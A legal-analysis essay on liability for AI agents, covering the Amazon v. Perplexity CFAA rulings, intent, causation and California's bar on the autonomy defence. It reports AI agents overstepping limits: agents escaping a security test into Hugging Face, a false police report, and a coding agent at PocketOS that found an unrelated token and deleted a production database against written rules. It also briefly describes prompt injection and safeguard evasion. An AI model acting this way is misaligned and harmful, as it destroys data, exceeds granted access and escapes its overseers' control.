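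Much of the dispute was about the user-agent string, a line of text a browser uses to identify itself to a website. Perplexity had decided not to use one that would reveal when the Assistant was active. Amazon wanted such a string so that it could block the Assistant without affecting ordinary Comet users.

On March 9, 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, sided with Amazon. She banned Perplexity's agent from Amazon.com and ordered the company to destroy the data that Comet had obtained, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The decision relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a site that brought together people's accounts on different social networks, and it kept using Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that Power needed Facebook's permission as well as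 its users'. Chesney likewise reasoned that Amazon's customers could not authorize Perplexity once Amazon had refused. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that appeal judges paused the ban before it took effect.

### "A tool, not a person"

On August 4, 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. They thought Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not decide whether it had authorization.

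The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the panel reads this to mean a person. However advanced the Assistant is, Smith wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Following *Van Buren*, the panel defined access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. It held that the user had entered Amazon's servers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not entered them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

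The phrase about tools and persons does not decide the case, though it has drawn most of the attention. The statutory definition the panel used, quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, covers corporations and companies as well as individuals. The statute's "whoever" therefore includes Perplexity, and a company can enter a computer using a tool. Both the shopper and Perplexity controlled the Assistant in some sense. The panel chose the shopper as the one who entered Amazon's computers largely because the messages to Amazon came from the shopper's computer.

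That fact also helped the panel distinguish *Power Ventures*. Power's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The judges in that case had also "assumed without discussion" that Power accessed Facebook, and had mostly analyzed authorization.

A district court decision, *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), was slightly closer to Perplexity's situation. BrandTotal offered a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users, and the court held that this was not access to Meta's servers. The Ninth Circuit panel acknowledged that the Assistant does more than collect data passively. In Ropes & Gray's reading, the decisive similarity was that neither company's servers communicated directly with the website's servers.

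The panel also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule matters even in a civil suit like Amazon's, because the same words define the crime. The judges reasoned that if Perplexity had accessed Amazon unlawfully, shoppers who had sent the Assistant there might be prosecuted for conspiracy or for aiding and abetting, and doubted that Congress had wanted this. The danger to shoppers may be smaller than the judges suggested, since aiding a crime requires intent to help bring it about, and few shoppers know what Amazon has forbidden Perplexity to do. But the broader argument for caution is a good one, because a court that stretches the CFAA to resolve a dispute between two companies also expands what prosecutors can charge.

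Amazon's second claim was under California's computer-crime law, which defines access more broadly and includes causing input to a computer's logical or memory functions. The panel rejected it for the same reason, saying that the law still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. This part of the opinion is less convincing, because a company that sends the navigation instructions plausibly causes the access, even if the user's browser sends the request.

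Finally, the panel found little evidence that Amazon would suffer serious harm without an injunction. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. The judges thought shoppers would blame the Assistant for that, because they had chosen to use it.

### What the ruling leaves open

The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the panel left authorization and the $5,000 loss undecided. Concealing the Assistant and evading Amazon's block matter mainly to authorization, so the dispute over the user-agent string remains unresolved. The case has gone back to the district court, and a fuller record could change the result.

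The panel also left open the possibility that a developer could control its AI agent in such a way that the developer itself gains entry. Cooley warns that agents carry more risk if they do not use the customer's computer as a relay. Many products already work differently from Comet. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, carries out tasks on its own virtual computer, so a shop would receive requests from that computer. If two customers typed the same order into two different products, a court might find that the customer entered the shop's computers in one case and the developer did in the other.

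Wu thinks this makes the location of the software a poor test and would ask whom the AI agent was acting for. Under this proposal, courts would presume that an agent carrying out a user's task has the user's own access rights. A website could rebut the presumption by showing that the developer had used the visit for its own purposes, for instance by using the customer's login for a separate commercial project. The idea comes from agency law, where an employee who goes off on personal business is no longer acting for the employer.

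Wu's test is difficult to apply because the website never sees the user's instruction. Wu replies that the website can examine the requests reaching its own servers and obtain the rest of the evidence from the developer during the lawsuit. That would help a company like Amazon, which can afford the lawsuit. The test is even harder to apply when an errand serves two parties. For example, a shopping agent that favours retailers who share revenue with its developer buys what the user wanted and makes money for the developer on the same visit. The test depends on whether the developer went beyond what the user's task required, and courts could easily disagree about where that point lies.

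Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, compares the ruling with *Cartoon Network*, where the customer who pressed the button had made the recording. He expects courts to look more and more closely at what software companies do to help their users, and to treat a company as the one that acted once its help crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line". He worries that defendants will face high legal costs and inconsistent results in the meantime.

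Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats. The facts were unclear, but Goldman understands that the brokers ran the software while RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster may or may not have to sue the brokers instead if it brought the case now. RMG's relaying may be a reason to treat it differently from Perplexity, whose servers did not contact Amazon.

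Under the ruling, Amazon may also have claims against users if they are the ones accessing its site, and the panel noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Goldman sees a dilemma here. If every site can forbid visits in its terms, people may become liable for doing ordinary things online, but if sites can't, even a refusal as clear as Amazon's has little legal effect. Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of customers who use AI agents against its rules, though it would risk losing buyers by doing so. Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had closed the account of anyone using the Assistant.

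### Amazon's paper towels

In August 2026 Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 of the Ninth Circuit's judges. It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that the decision should not "occupy the field" when there was so little other case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026).

Amazon argued that a user may type "order paper towels" and Perplexity's system will then decide to enter Amazon's store, present the saved login and click through the secured pages. In that case, Amazon said, the user never chose to visit Amazon and Perplexity made all the decisions. On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep the Assistant out and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

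The argument still exposes a weakness in the ruling. Someone who says "buy this kettle on Amazon" has chosen the site, while someone who just asks for paper towels has left that choice to the software. The panel's reasoning would probably make the user the visitor in both cases, because the browser request comes from the user's computer. But the CFAA requires intentional access, and it is hard to see how a person can intentionally enter a site that they did not know the software would visit. A user could reply that they deliberately handed over the choice, just as a person who tells a taxi driver to find any open pharmacy means to go wherever the driver stops. That reply works for shops, but not for sites that no reasonable user would expect the software to visit.

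### Intrusions that nobody wanted

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026. Anthropic has also disclosed intrusions by AI agents and a false tip to the police.

If AI agents are tools, it is fairly easy to say who entered Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI was the agents' developer, deployer and user, and no customer had given the instruction. It is harder to say whether OpenAI entered "intentionally".

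A company has no mind of its own, so US courts generally convict one based on what its employees did and intended in the course of their work. If no employee meant the software to enter another company's systems, courts have no employee's intent to attribute to the company. The intent can't come from the software either, because it is not a person. Gabriel Weil warns that, because of this gap, nobody might be liable for such an act.

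The gap does not protect people who want the intrusion. Someone who tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's records has used a tool to commit a crime, and it is no defence that the agent chose the method. Federal law also punishes anyone who willfully causes another to carry out a criminal act as if they had done it themselves.

False reports raise the same issue. Giving false information to the police is typically a crime only if the person giving it knows that it is false. An AI agent might send the police a false report, and the person who set it to work might not know that the report exists, let alone that it is false.

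### Whether a lesser state of mind would do

Criminal law does not always require that somebody wanted the result. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that has influenced the criminal law of many states, distinguishes four states of mind, and each would apply differently to a company whose AI agents break out of a test.

| State of mind | What it means | When it would fit a company testing AI agents |
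|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious aim is to bring about the result | Staff wanted the agents to enter the outside system |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of the result | Staff saw that the agents were getting in and let them continue |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Staff had been warned that the agents might escape and ran the test without fixing the problem |
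| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | Staff never considered the risk, although competent testers would have |

A surprised company might well fall into one of the last two rows. That would be enough for some offences, but not for the CFAA's basic one. Congress changed that provision's wording from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986, partly to spare people who enter someone else's files by mistake.

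The CFAA contains an offence of recklessly causing damage to a computer, and another that requires no particular state of mind about the damage. But both apply only to someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorization. They would not cover a person whose carelessness let an AI agent get into someone else's computer if that person never intended the access.

A prosecutor could try to use statistics to prove that a developer acted knowingly. A developer whose agents carry out millions of tasks may be practically certain that some of them will eventually enter computers they shouldn't. Courts are unlikely to accept this as proof on its own. A construction company may be just as certain that someone will be hurt on its sites over the next ten years, but that doesn't mean it knowingly injures that worker. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US tort law, would allow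 similar reasoning in civil cases only when the expected harm is to a particular victim or someone in a small group in one area.

Deliberate ignorance is a better way to prove knowledge. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, that a defendant can be treated as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An executive who suspects that an agent is inside another firm's network, and has the monitoring turned off to avoid finding out, would be at serious risk of being treated as knowing it was there. The rule does not cover an executive who never considered the possibility.

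The first escape may surprise everyone, but if the company repeats the test with the same safeguards, its managers know what can happen. Repeating the test would be strong evidence of recklessness, but it would not establish intent unless the managers had come to accept the intrusion as part of the test. Weil's warning therefore applies to the CFAA's entry offence even when the facts are fairly bad for the company, though it would not apply to a statute that made it a crime to release dangerous software recklessly.

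### Objective standards, or intent inferred from behaviour

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), on which Wu also draws, law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin offered one way to handle the problem of intent. They start from the premise that current AI programs "do not have intentions in the way that humans do". If liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by using software instead of a person. They would therefore hold the people and companies that employ AI to objective standards of conduct, such as the standard of reasonable care already used in negligence law. Another objective technique is to presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do.

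A reasonable-care standard would suit a civil claim over the Hugging Face breach, because a court could apply it without any theory of the agents' intent. The presumption is much harder to use in a criminal case. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of voluntary acts. Prosecutors have to prove intent when it is part of the crime. Judges could not use a presumption to fill the gap in the CFAA, so Congress would have to write an offence that requires less than intent.

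There is also a moral objection to an objective criminal standard. People generally think a burglar has done something worse than a landlord who forgot to lock the gate, even if the neighbours lose the same amount. An objective standard could put an engineer who misjudged a safeguard in the same category as the burglar. Civil liability avoids most of this difficulty because it is mainly about who should pay.

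Gervais and Nay would instead infer intent from function. Juries already infer a human defendant's intent from behaviour, since they can't see into the defendant's mind. If a man tries a locked door, walks round the house and then forces a window, they can conclude that he meant to get in. An AI agent behaves in a similar way when it keeps working towards a forbidden system and changes its approach each time something stops it. A court that accepted this comparison could keep the wording of existing statutes and still distinguish a determined intrusion from an accidental one.

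But even if a court finds intent in the software, it still needs a person or company to hold responsible. With a human employee, the court attributes the employee's intent to the company. The Ninth Circuit has called an AI agent a tool, and the law has no established rule for attributing a tool's intent to its owner. If courts created one, a developer that had taken every known precaution would be as guilty as one that had taken none, because the inference would depend only on the agent's behaviour. That result seems hard to justify just to preserve the word "intentionally". The agent's behaviour is more useful as evidence of what people could have foreseen. If earlier tests had shown the same persistence, the developer's staff would find it difficult to say that the next intrusion was unforeseeable.

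The Hawley-Murphy bill in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is closer to the approach of Ayres and Balkin, because it would judge developers by whether they had reasonably restricted their models' ability to hack. Nobody would have to prove that a person at the company wanted the intrusion. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, the dispute would be about what the developer had tested, what it had learned from previous incidents and which restrictions were practical at the time. The bill would help Amazon much less, because Amazon's complaint is that an AI agent shopped with a customer's own login, and a developer could fairly deny that this is hacking.

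### The paper buyer's visit

The hypothetical purchasing agent also entered a website whose terms forbid AI agents. The employee had asked for paper without naming the supplier, so this case is very similar to Amazon's paper towel example.

If the AI agent runs in the employee's browser, the Ninth Circuit's ruling suggests that the employee accessed the site, and the employer may have to answer for what the employee did at work. If it runs on the software company's servers, those servers contact the supplier directly, and the software company becomes a plausible defendant. No appeals court has decided such a case. The model developer is a less likely defendant, unless its own systems also operate the agent.

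A claim under the CFAA would probably fail no matter who made the visit. The catalogue may be open to anyone, and under *hiQ*, visiting a public page is not access "without authorization". Even under *Power Ventures*, the most helpful precedent for website owners, breaking a site's terms of use is not enough on its own for liability. The supplier would also need $5,000 in losses. The statute counts costs such as investigating an intrusion and restoring systems, and one automated visit is unlikely to cause that much expense. As for intent, the employee wanted paper, the software company wanted its product to visit suppliers in general, and neither had heard of this supplier's ban.

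The supplier could have a stronger case if it wrote to the employer and the software company telling them to keep the AI agent out, blocked the agent, and then found it back on the site the following week after a software update. The supplier could then argue that it had withdrawn permission, as Facebook did, and show that both companies knew of the ban, which would make further visits look deliberate. It would still have to prove which company accessed the site and that it had lost enough money.

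If the AI agent had instead entered the supplier's private accounts while looking for a better price, the entry would clearly be unauthorized. But if neither the employee nor anyone at the software company had wanted or expected it, the supplier would face the same problem of intent as Hugging Face, and a negligence claim would be more promising.

For the ordinary visit, the supplier could instead sue for trespass to chattels, an old tort that covers interference with someone's belongings. But California's Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that electronic contact counts only if it damages the computer or impairs how it works. The supplier could also sue for breach of its terms if it can show that somebody agreed to them. Its losses may be difficult to identify, though, because the visit ended with an order for $50,000 of paper.

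## Deciding whether the agent's own choices break the causal chain

When nobody meant an AI agent to do harm, the injured person will usually sue for negligence and must prove that a company's carelessness caused the injury. Stanciuc reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, so safety may depend a good deal on how courts handle causation. An obvious defense for companies is that the agent chose to do the harmful act and nobody told it to.

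### Would the harm have happened anyway?

A court first compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had been careful. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, conduct is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Lawyers call this a but-for cause. The purchasing agent in the paper case could not have deleted the shared folder if the employer had never given it access, so giving it access was a but-for cause of the loss.

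The test rules out very little. Even the employee's need for paper passes it, because the folder would have survived without that need. The test is mainly useful for dismissing carelessness that made no difference, such as a failure to train staff in approving deletions when the software never asked for approval.

AI agents complicate the comparison because the same instruction can lead to different actions on different runs. The answer is fairly easy if the missing precaution is an approval gate, since the software could not have deleted anything until a person agreed. But nobody can be sure that the agent would have followed a warning in the system prompt.

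Experts could rerun the task many times with and without the warning. Suppose the agent deletes the folder in 4 of every 100 runs without the warning and in 1 of every 100 with it. The warning prevents three out of four deletions, so there is a 75% chance that it would have prevented this one. That is enough in a civil case, where the plaintiff only has to show that the warning would more likely than not have prevented the deletion. If the warning only reduces deletions from 4 to 3, the chance is 25% and the claim fails. Courts use similar arithmetic in toxic substance cases, where some ask whether exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease.

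### The risks that made the conduct careless

But-for causes stretch back indefinitely, so tort law adds a limit, traditionally called proximate cause. Section 29 of the Restatement confines liability to harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Some judges also use proximate cause to explain who made a copy in copyright cases.

In one of the Restatement's examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. The hunter was careless, and the toe would otherwise be fine. But the hunter is not liable for the injury, because handing over the gun was careless due to the risk that it would go off, and an unloaded gun would have broken the toe just as well.

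A plaintiff therefore has to match the harm to a particular failure. If the software company behind the purchasing agent failed to enforce spending limits, it created a risk of overspending. An employer left with $50,000 of paper could rely on that failure, but the firm that lost the folder could not. That firm would have to find another fault, such as the lack of a check before deletions.

### What counts as a superseding cause

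Another event usually occurs between a company's carelessness and the injury. Courts sometimes treat that event as a superseding cause, which ends the company's responsibility. Superseding causes have usually been either free, deliberate human acts or extraordinary events.

In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a man struck a match and ignited gasoline that had leaked from a railway's tank car. Witnesses disagreed about whether he was lighting a cigar or trying to start a fire. The court held that the railway could be liable if he had been careless, but not if he had acted maliciously, although the explosion would have been the same.

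English judges considered an earlier version of the problem in *Scott v. Shepherd* (1773). Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a market. Two men in turn threw it away from themselves and their goods, and it burst in Scott's face. The court held Shepherd liable, and one judge explained that the two men had not been "free agents". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré later argued in *Causation in the Law* that courts tend to trace a harm back to a free, deliberate and informed human act and stop there.

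The newer Restatement gives intervening acts less independent importance. When a force of nature or someone's independent act also contributed to the harm, section 34 applies the same limit as section 29. A deliberate crime therefore doesn't end liability if the risk of that crime was the reason to take care. For example, a hotel that doesn't put locks on its bedroom doors can still be liable to a guest whose room is burgled.

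An AI agent's choice is not a free human act. The Ninth Circuit has called one such agent a tool, and courts are already used to dealing with choices made by nonhumans. If a farmer leaves a gate open and a cow wanders onto the road, the farmer may be liable to a driver who hits it, even though the cow chose where to go.

A software choice could more plausibly count as an extraordinary event. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch* (1899), a tram driver was speeding when a tree blew down onto the tram. The tram would not have been there at the legal speed, but speeding did not make the tree fall, and the court did not hold it against him. An AI agent's strange behaviour is rarely a coincidence of that kind, because it comes from the same software whose testing or permissions the plaintiff complains about. Rarity alone is also a weak argument for a developer whose agents carry out millions of tasks.

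### How to describe what the agent did

Whether an event looks extraordinary depends on how specifically it is described. In *United Novelty v. Daniels* (1949), a young man in Mississippi was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a small room with a lit gas heater. A rat ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back, and the vapour exploded, killing the young man. The court upheld the employer's liability even though nobody could have predicted what the rat did, because the danger of using gasoline near a flame was obvious.

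England's Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v. Turner* (1963). A worker knocked a cement cover into a vat of very hot liquid. Everyone knew the liquid could splash, but nobody knew the cover would react with the heat and make the liquid erupt a minute or two later. The court treated the eruption as a different danger from a splash, so the burned plaintiff lost. He would probably have won if the judges had described the risk as burns from hot liquid.

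Whether an AI agent's act seems foreseeable can depend on how specifically it is described. A plaintiff will say that the agent deleted files it was not asked to touch, which is a familiar problem that any competent developer could foresee. A defendant will say that on a particular Friday the agent failed to log in, searched for another password, found one in an unrelated file and used it to erase a database, which nobody is likely to have foreseen.

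The developer has a reasonable argument for the long description. Negligence law requires people to guard against dangers they could reasonably anticipate, and any harm is foreseeable if it is described generally enough. "The agent does something harmful" covers every accident an AI agent could cause, so a court that accepted this description would in effect turn negligence into strict liability. A developer can't write a safeguard against a sequence of steps that no one has imagined, and it doesn't control where its customers install the product. Similarly, a driving school is not liable for every crash by its former pupils.

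However, developers sell AI agents for their ability to find steps that nobody has planned. It would be odd if a company could advertise this ability and then call an unplanned step an extraordinary event when it hurts somebody. The driving school's pupils also differ from an AI agent because they are free adults who answer for themselves.

Section 29 offers a way to choose the description of the risk, because it ties the risk to the carelessness. If the plaintiff says that a reasonable developer would have required approval before deletions, the relevant risk is unwanted deletion, and how the agent came to delete something hardly matters. If the plaintiff cannot name anything the developer should have done beyond making a safer agent, the claim fails because there is no breach. The developer's worry about unlimited liability is therefore mostly a reason to insist on proof of a specific failure.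 An unforeseen choice by the agent should end liability only if the missing precaution was not meant to prevent that kind of harm. Juries usually decide such questions, though, and two juries could easily disagree.

### What California's statute bars

California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants from asserting as a defense that an AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm.

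The three verbs cover the whole chain, since a model developer has developed the AI, a product developer has at least modified or used it, and deployers and users have used it. The definition of AI is also broad. It covers systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their input how to generate outputs, which includes both simple chatbots and AI agents.

The same section still allows a defendant to raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and to offer evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". A jury can use such evidence when it assigns percentages of fault.

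So a developer may not argue to a California jury that it isn't liable because its agent acted on its own. It may argue that no competent developer could have foreseen this kind of harm, that the harm would have happened anyway, or that the deployer handed over a password it should have protected. The permitted and forbidden arguments can be very similar. "The agent did something nobody could have predicted" is evidence about foreseeability, but a lawyer who adds "so the agent, and not my client, caused the harm" is probably making the forbidden defence.

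The statute therefore changes less than its wording suggests. Under the ordinary rules, a tool's choice was already unlikely to be a superseding cause, and developers can still make the best version of their argument, which rests on foreseeability. The statute's clearest effect is that a defendant cannot avoid liability simply by blaming the software. The plaintiff must still prove negligence, and the statute creates no strict liability. A defendant might use the words "person or entity" to argue that the AI agent is an entity with its own share of fault, but that would revive the defence that the statute abolishes.

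### Ferguson's view of tools

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has taken a similar position in consumer protection. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that, at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, Ferguson criticised companies that talk about AI agents as though they were people. He argued that if someone told a tool to do something and it did, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, he promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman. Ferguson also said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told.

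His remarks indicate how the FTC may use its power over unfair and deceptive business practices, though, as Brinsa points out, they are not law. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes an FTC inquiry into the dangers that AI companies' technology poses to consumers. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the inquiry reportedly examines safety controls on agents and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments.

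Ferguson has been much more lenient where a human user comes between the company and the harm. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake consumer reviews. He thought a company selling a product with lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review earlier investigations for theories that "unduly burden AI innovation" (Holland & Knight, 2026). The FTC set the Rytr order aside that December.

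The two positions are compatible. A customer who writes fake reviews makes a free human choice, which may separate the company from the harm, but an AI agent that picks its own steps does not make one. *Watson* draws a similar distinction between the malicious man with the match and the careless one. Ferguson's account of the facts is less reliable, because an AI agent doesn't always do what it is told. It can break its written instructions while staying within the access it has, and then a court has to look at who gave it that access.

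### Reading human fault from the software

*Operational Agency* proposes a method for doing that. Mukherjee and Chang argue in *Operational Agency* that an AI system's autonomy hides human choices and makes it harder to prove what anyone could foresee. They would have courts study three features of the software as evidence about the people behind it:

- its goals, as evidence of intent
- its ability to predict outcomes, as evidence of what people could have foreseen
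- its safeguards, as evidence of whether people took reasonable care

The AI system would not become a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang call their idea a "permeable" legal fiction because the court looks through the software to the people who shaped it. They contrast it with the corporation, a legal fiction that can shield the people behind it.

They add a graph of the causal interactions among people, organisations and AI systems. In the paper case, one line would run from the deleted folder to the purchasing agent. Others would run from the agent to the employer that gave it access, the software company that decided what needed approval, and the model developer. A court would then compare the evidence of fault at each point. With a single agent, an ordinary list of what everyone did would work about as well. The graph should be more useful when an AI agent starts dozens of others and several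 of them together cause the harm.

The evidence about prediction is the most original part of the proposal, but its value varies. If a system's records show that it repeatedly rated an action as risky, a developer who had those records will struggle to call the risk unforeseeable, just as a drug company would with a side effect that appeared in its own trials. But Mukherjee and Chang would also count knowledge contained in the training data. This could make almost any harm foreseeable, because large models learn from a substantial part of the public internet, where somebody has written about nearly every danger. Timing also matters, because a warning that the software generated one second before a deletion doesn't show what its developer knew a month earlier.

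An accident in October 2023 illustrates the problem. A driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian who was trapped under it. Its sensors had tracked her, but the software misclassified the collision and began its standard manoeuvre of pulling over. There was no human driver to blame, so the inquiry had to concentrate on the design. An engineer might never have pictured that exact accident, but someone designing a car's response to a collision can consider the possibility that a person is underneath when the car starts moving again.

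A developer can't defend weak safeguards merely by showing that its competitors' are just as weak. *Operational Agency* cites *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and their barges sank. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be behind on safety.

### When everybody was careful

Even perfect evidence about design may show that nobody was negligent. Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the radio opinion, later reasoned that a person is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

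Suppose an approval gate costs $2 of an employee's time per task, and a deletion like the one in the paper case costs $200,000. If the agent deletes such a folder once in 10,000 tasks, the expected loss is $20 per task, and leaving out the gate is careless. If it does so once in a million tasks, the expected loss is 20 cents, and leaving out the gate is reasonable. At that lower rate, over ten million tasks, the businesses using the agent save $20 million by skipping approvals, while ten firms lose $2 million between them and cannot claim negligence over the missing gate.

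Strict liability would make somebody pay them. It wouldn't necessarily save any folders, because paying $2 million is still cheaper than the approvals. But it might make companies think harder about how often to use the agent, something negligence courts seldom examine.

Gabriel Weil makes a broader version of this argument in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He thinks developers of the most advanced systems could take all the care a court would demand and still impose serious risks, because nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe. He would treat training and deploying them as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, for which the operator is liable even without fault.

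The gap he describes is real, but it is not unique to AI. People injured by careful drivers often get nothing in negligence either. The gap is more troubling when the potential loss is enormous and the known precautions are poor, and a purchasing agent is far from meeting those conditions. Traditional strict liability for dangerous activities also concerns physical harm, so it would be poorly suited to a lost folder.

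### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. An AI coding agent deleted its production database, the live data its customers rely on. The AI Incident Database dates the loss to April 24, 2026.

AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes an agent whose credentials failed to match during a routine task in a staging environment, a separate area for testing. The agent searched the code and found an API token, a kind of password for software, in a file unrelated to the task. In nine seconds, it used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, which erased the production database stored there and the backups.

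| Party | Role | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deployer and user | Gave the agent written safety rules, but left a token that could delete production data within its reach |
| Anysphere, which makes Cursor | Product developer | Supplied a coding agent that ran the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it |
| Anthropic | Model developer | Supplied Claude Opus 4.6, the model on which the agent ran |
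| Railway | Cloud provider | Accepted the token and deleted the volume at once |

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, puts much of the blame on Cursor's agent, Railway's API and an industry that promotes safety faster than it delivers it. The agent generated the "confession" after the deletion. According to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, it included an admission that the agent had guessed instead of checking. Such text is weak evidence of causation, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of an action that doesn't match what led to it.

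The conduct of PocketOS, Anysphere and Railway easily passes the but-for test, because the data would have survived if the token had been elsewhere, if Cursor had stopped for confirmation, or if Railway had delayed the deletion. The agent deleted the data despite written rules against doing so, which illustrates how much easier it is to prove causation for a missing barrier than for a missing instruction.

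Railway's part shows most clearly why the agent's choice is unlikely to be a superseding cause. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Railway as saying that its API had run deletions immediately, "with no way to undo it". A delay before deletion protects customers from unwanted deletions by tired engineers and faulty scripts as well as AI agents. If a reasonable provider would have had one, it doesn't matter that nobody at Railway foresaw an agent looking for passwords.

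The same reasoning applies to Anysphere if a reasonable product developer would have required confirmation before a destructive command. Anysphere could reply that PocketOS, as the deployer, was better placed to keep the token away from the agent. PocketOS would find it harder to call the agent's choice unforeseeable, because people restrict tokens to prevent misuse. Anthropic's position is different because a plaintiff who pointed to the model's guess would also have to identify what a careful model developer should have done about it in training or testing, and show that this would probably have prevented the deletion.

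Railway later recovered the data and changed the API. Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that the earlier design was negligent, but can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the defendant disputes that. The car rental businesses temporarily lost access to their reservations. Because that harm is mostly financial, they would probably seek compensation first under their contracts with PocketOS.

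### When a person intervenes

A defendant has a stronger argument that a human's act broke the causal chain than that the software's choice did, but the argument doesn't always succeed. Suppose a user tricks a general-purpose AI agent into ignoring its safeguards and emptying a stranger's bank account. The developer can argue that the theft, a free and deliberate human act, supersedes anything the developer did. That argument is weaker if the developer knew a simple trick could get past the safeguards and didn't fix the problem. Under section 34, a court would then ask whether preventing this kind of theft was one of the reasons for having the safeguards.

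Outsiders can also interfere without touching the user's computer. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document. The AI agent reads them while doing its job and may follow them as though they came from the user. For example, a supplier's page could contain instructions in invisible text for AI purchasing agents to forward their company's customer list.

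An attacker who uses prompt injection acts deliberately and is liable if anyone can find them. But the attack is well known, and an agent that reads strangers' web pages will encounter instructions they have written. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable for an attack on a tenant in a hallway because the landlord had let security decline despite knowing about earlier crimes in the building. A developer or deployer who ignores prompt injection is in a similar position. No known defence stops every attack, so a company that used sensible safeguards and limited the agent's access might still win because it was not careless.

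Chatbot lawsuits raise the question of whether the injured user's own act breaks the causal chain. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause because they regarded it as voluntary, but they made exceptions, such as when the defendant had a duty to look after the person. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the product liability claim and, according to *Operational Agency*, distinguished the chatbot's content from its design.

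That distinction helps with causation. If the design was defective because it could deepen a vulnerable child's distress, self-harm is part of the risk that made it defective, so under section 34 the child's self-harm would not automatically break the causal chain. But the judge had to take the mother's allegations as true at that stage and made no finding on what caused the death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided causation.

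The company had also argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. A company that seeks constitutional protection for its software's words will find it awkward to argue in the same case that the software acted alone.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. OpenAI has answered that he misused the product, including by getting around its safety measures. The California Civil Code leaves room for this defence because the defence rests on a person's conduct and what the company could foresee, not on the chatbot's autonomy. It may not deserve to succeed, though, because a company that expects distressed teenagers to use its chatbot can also expect some of them to ignore a warning.

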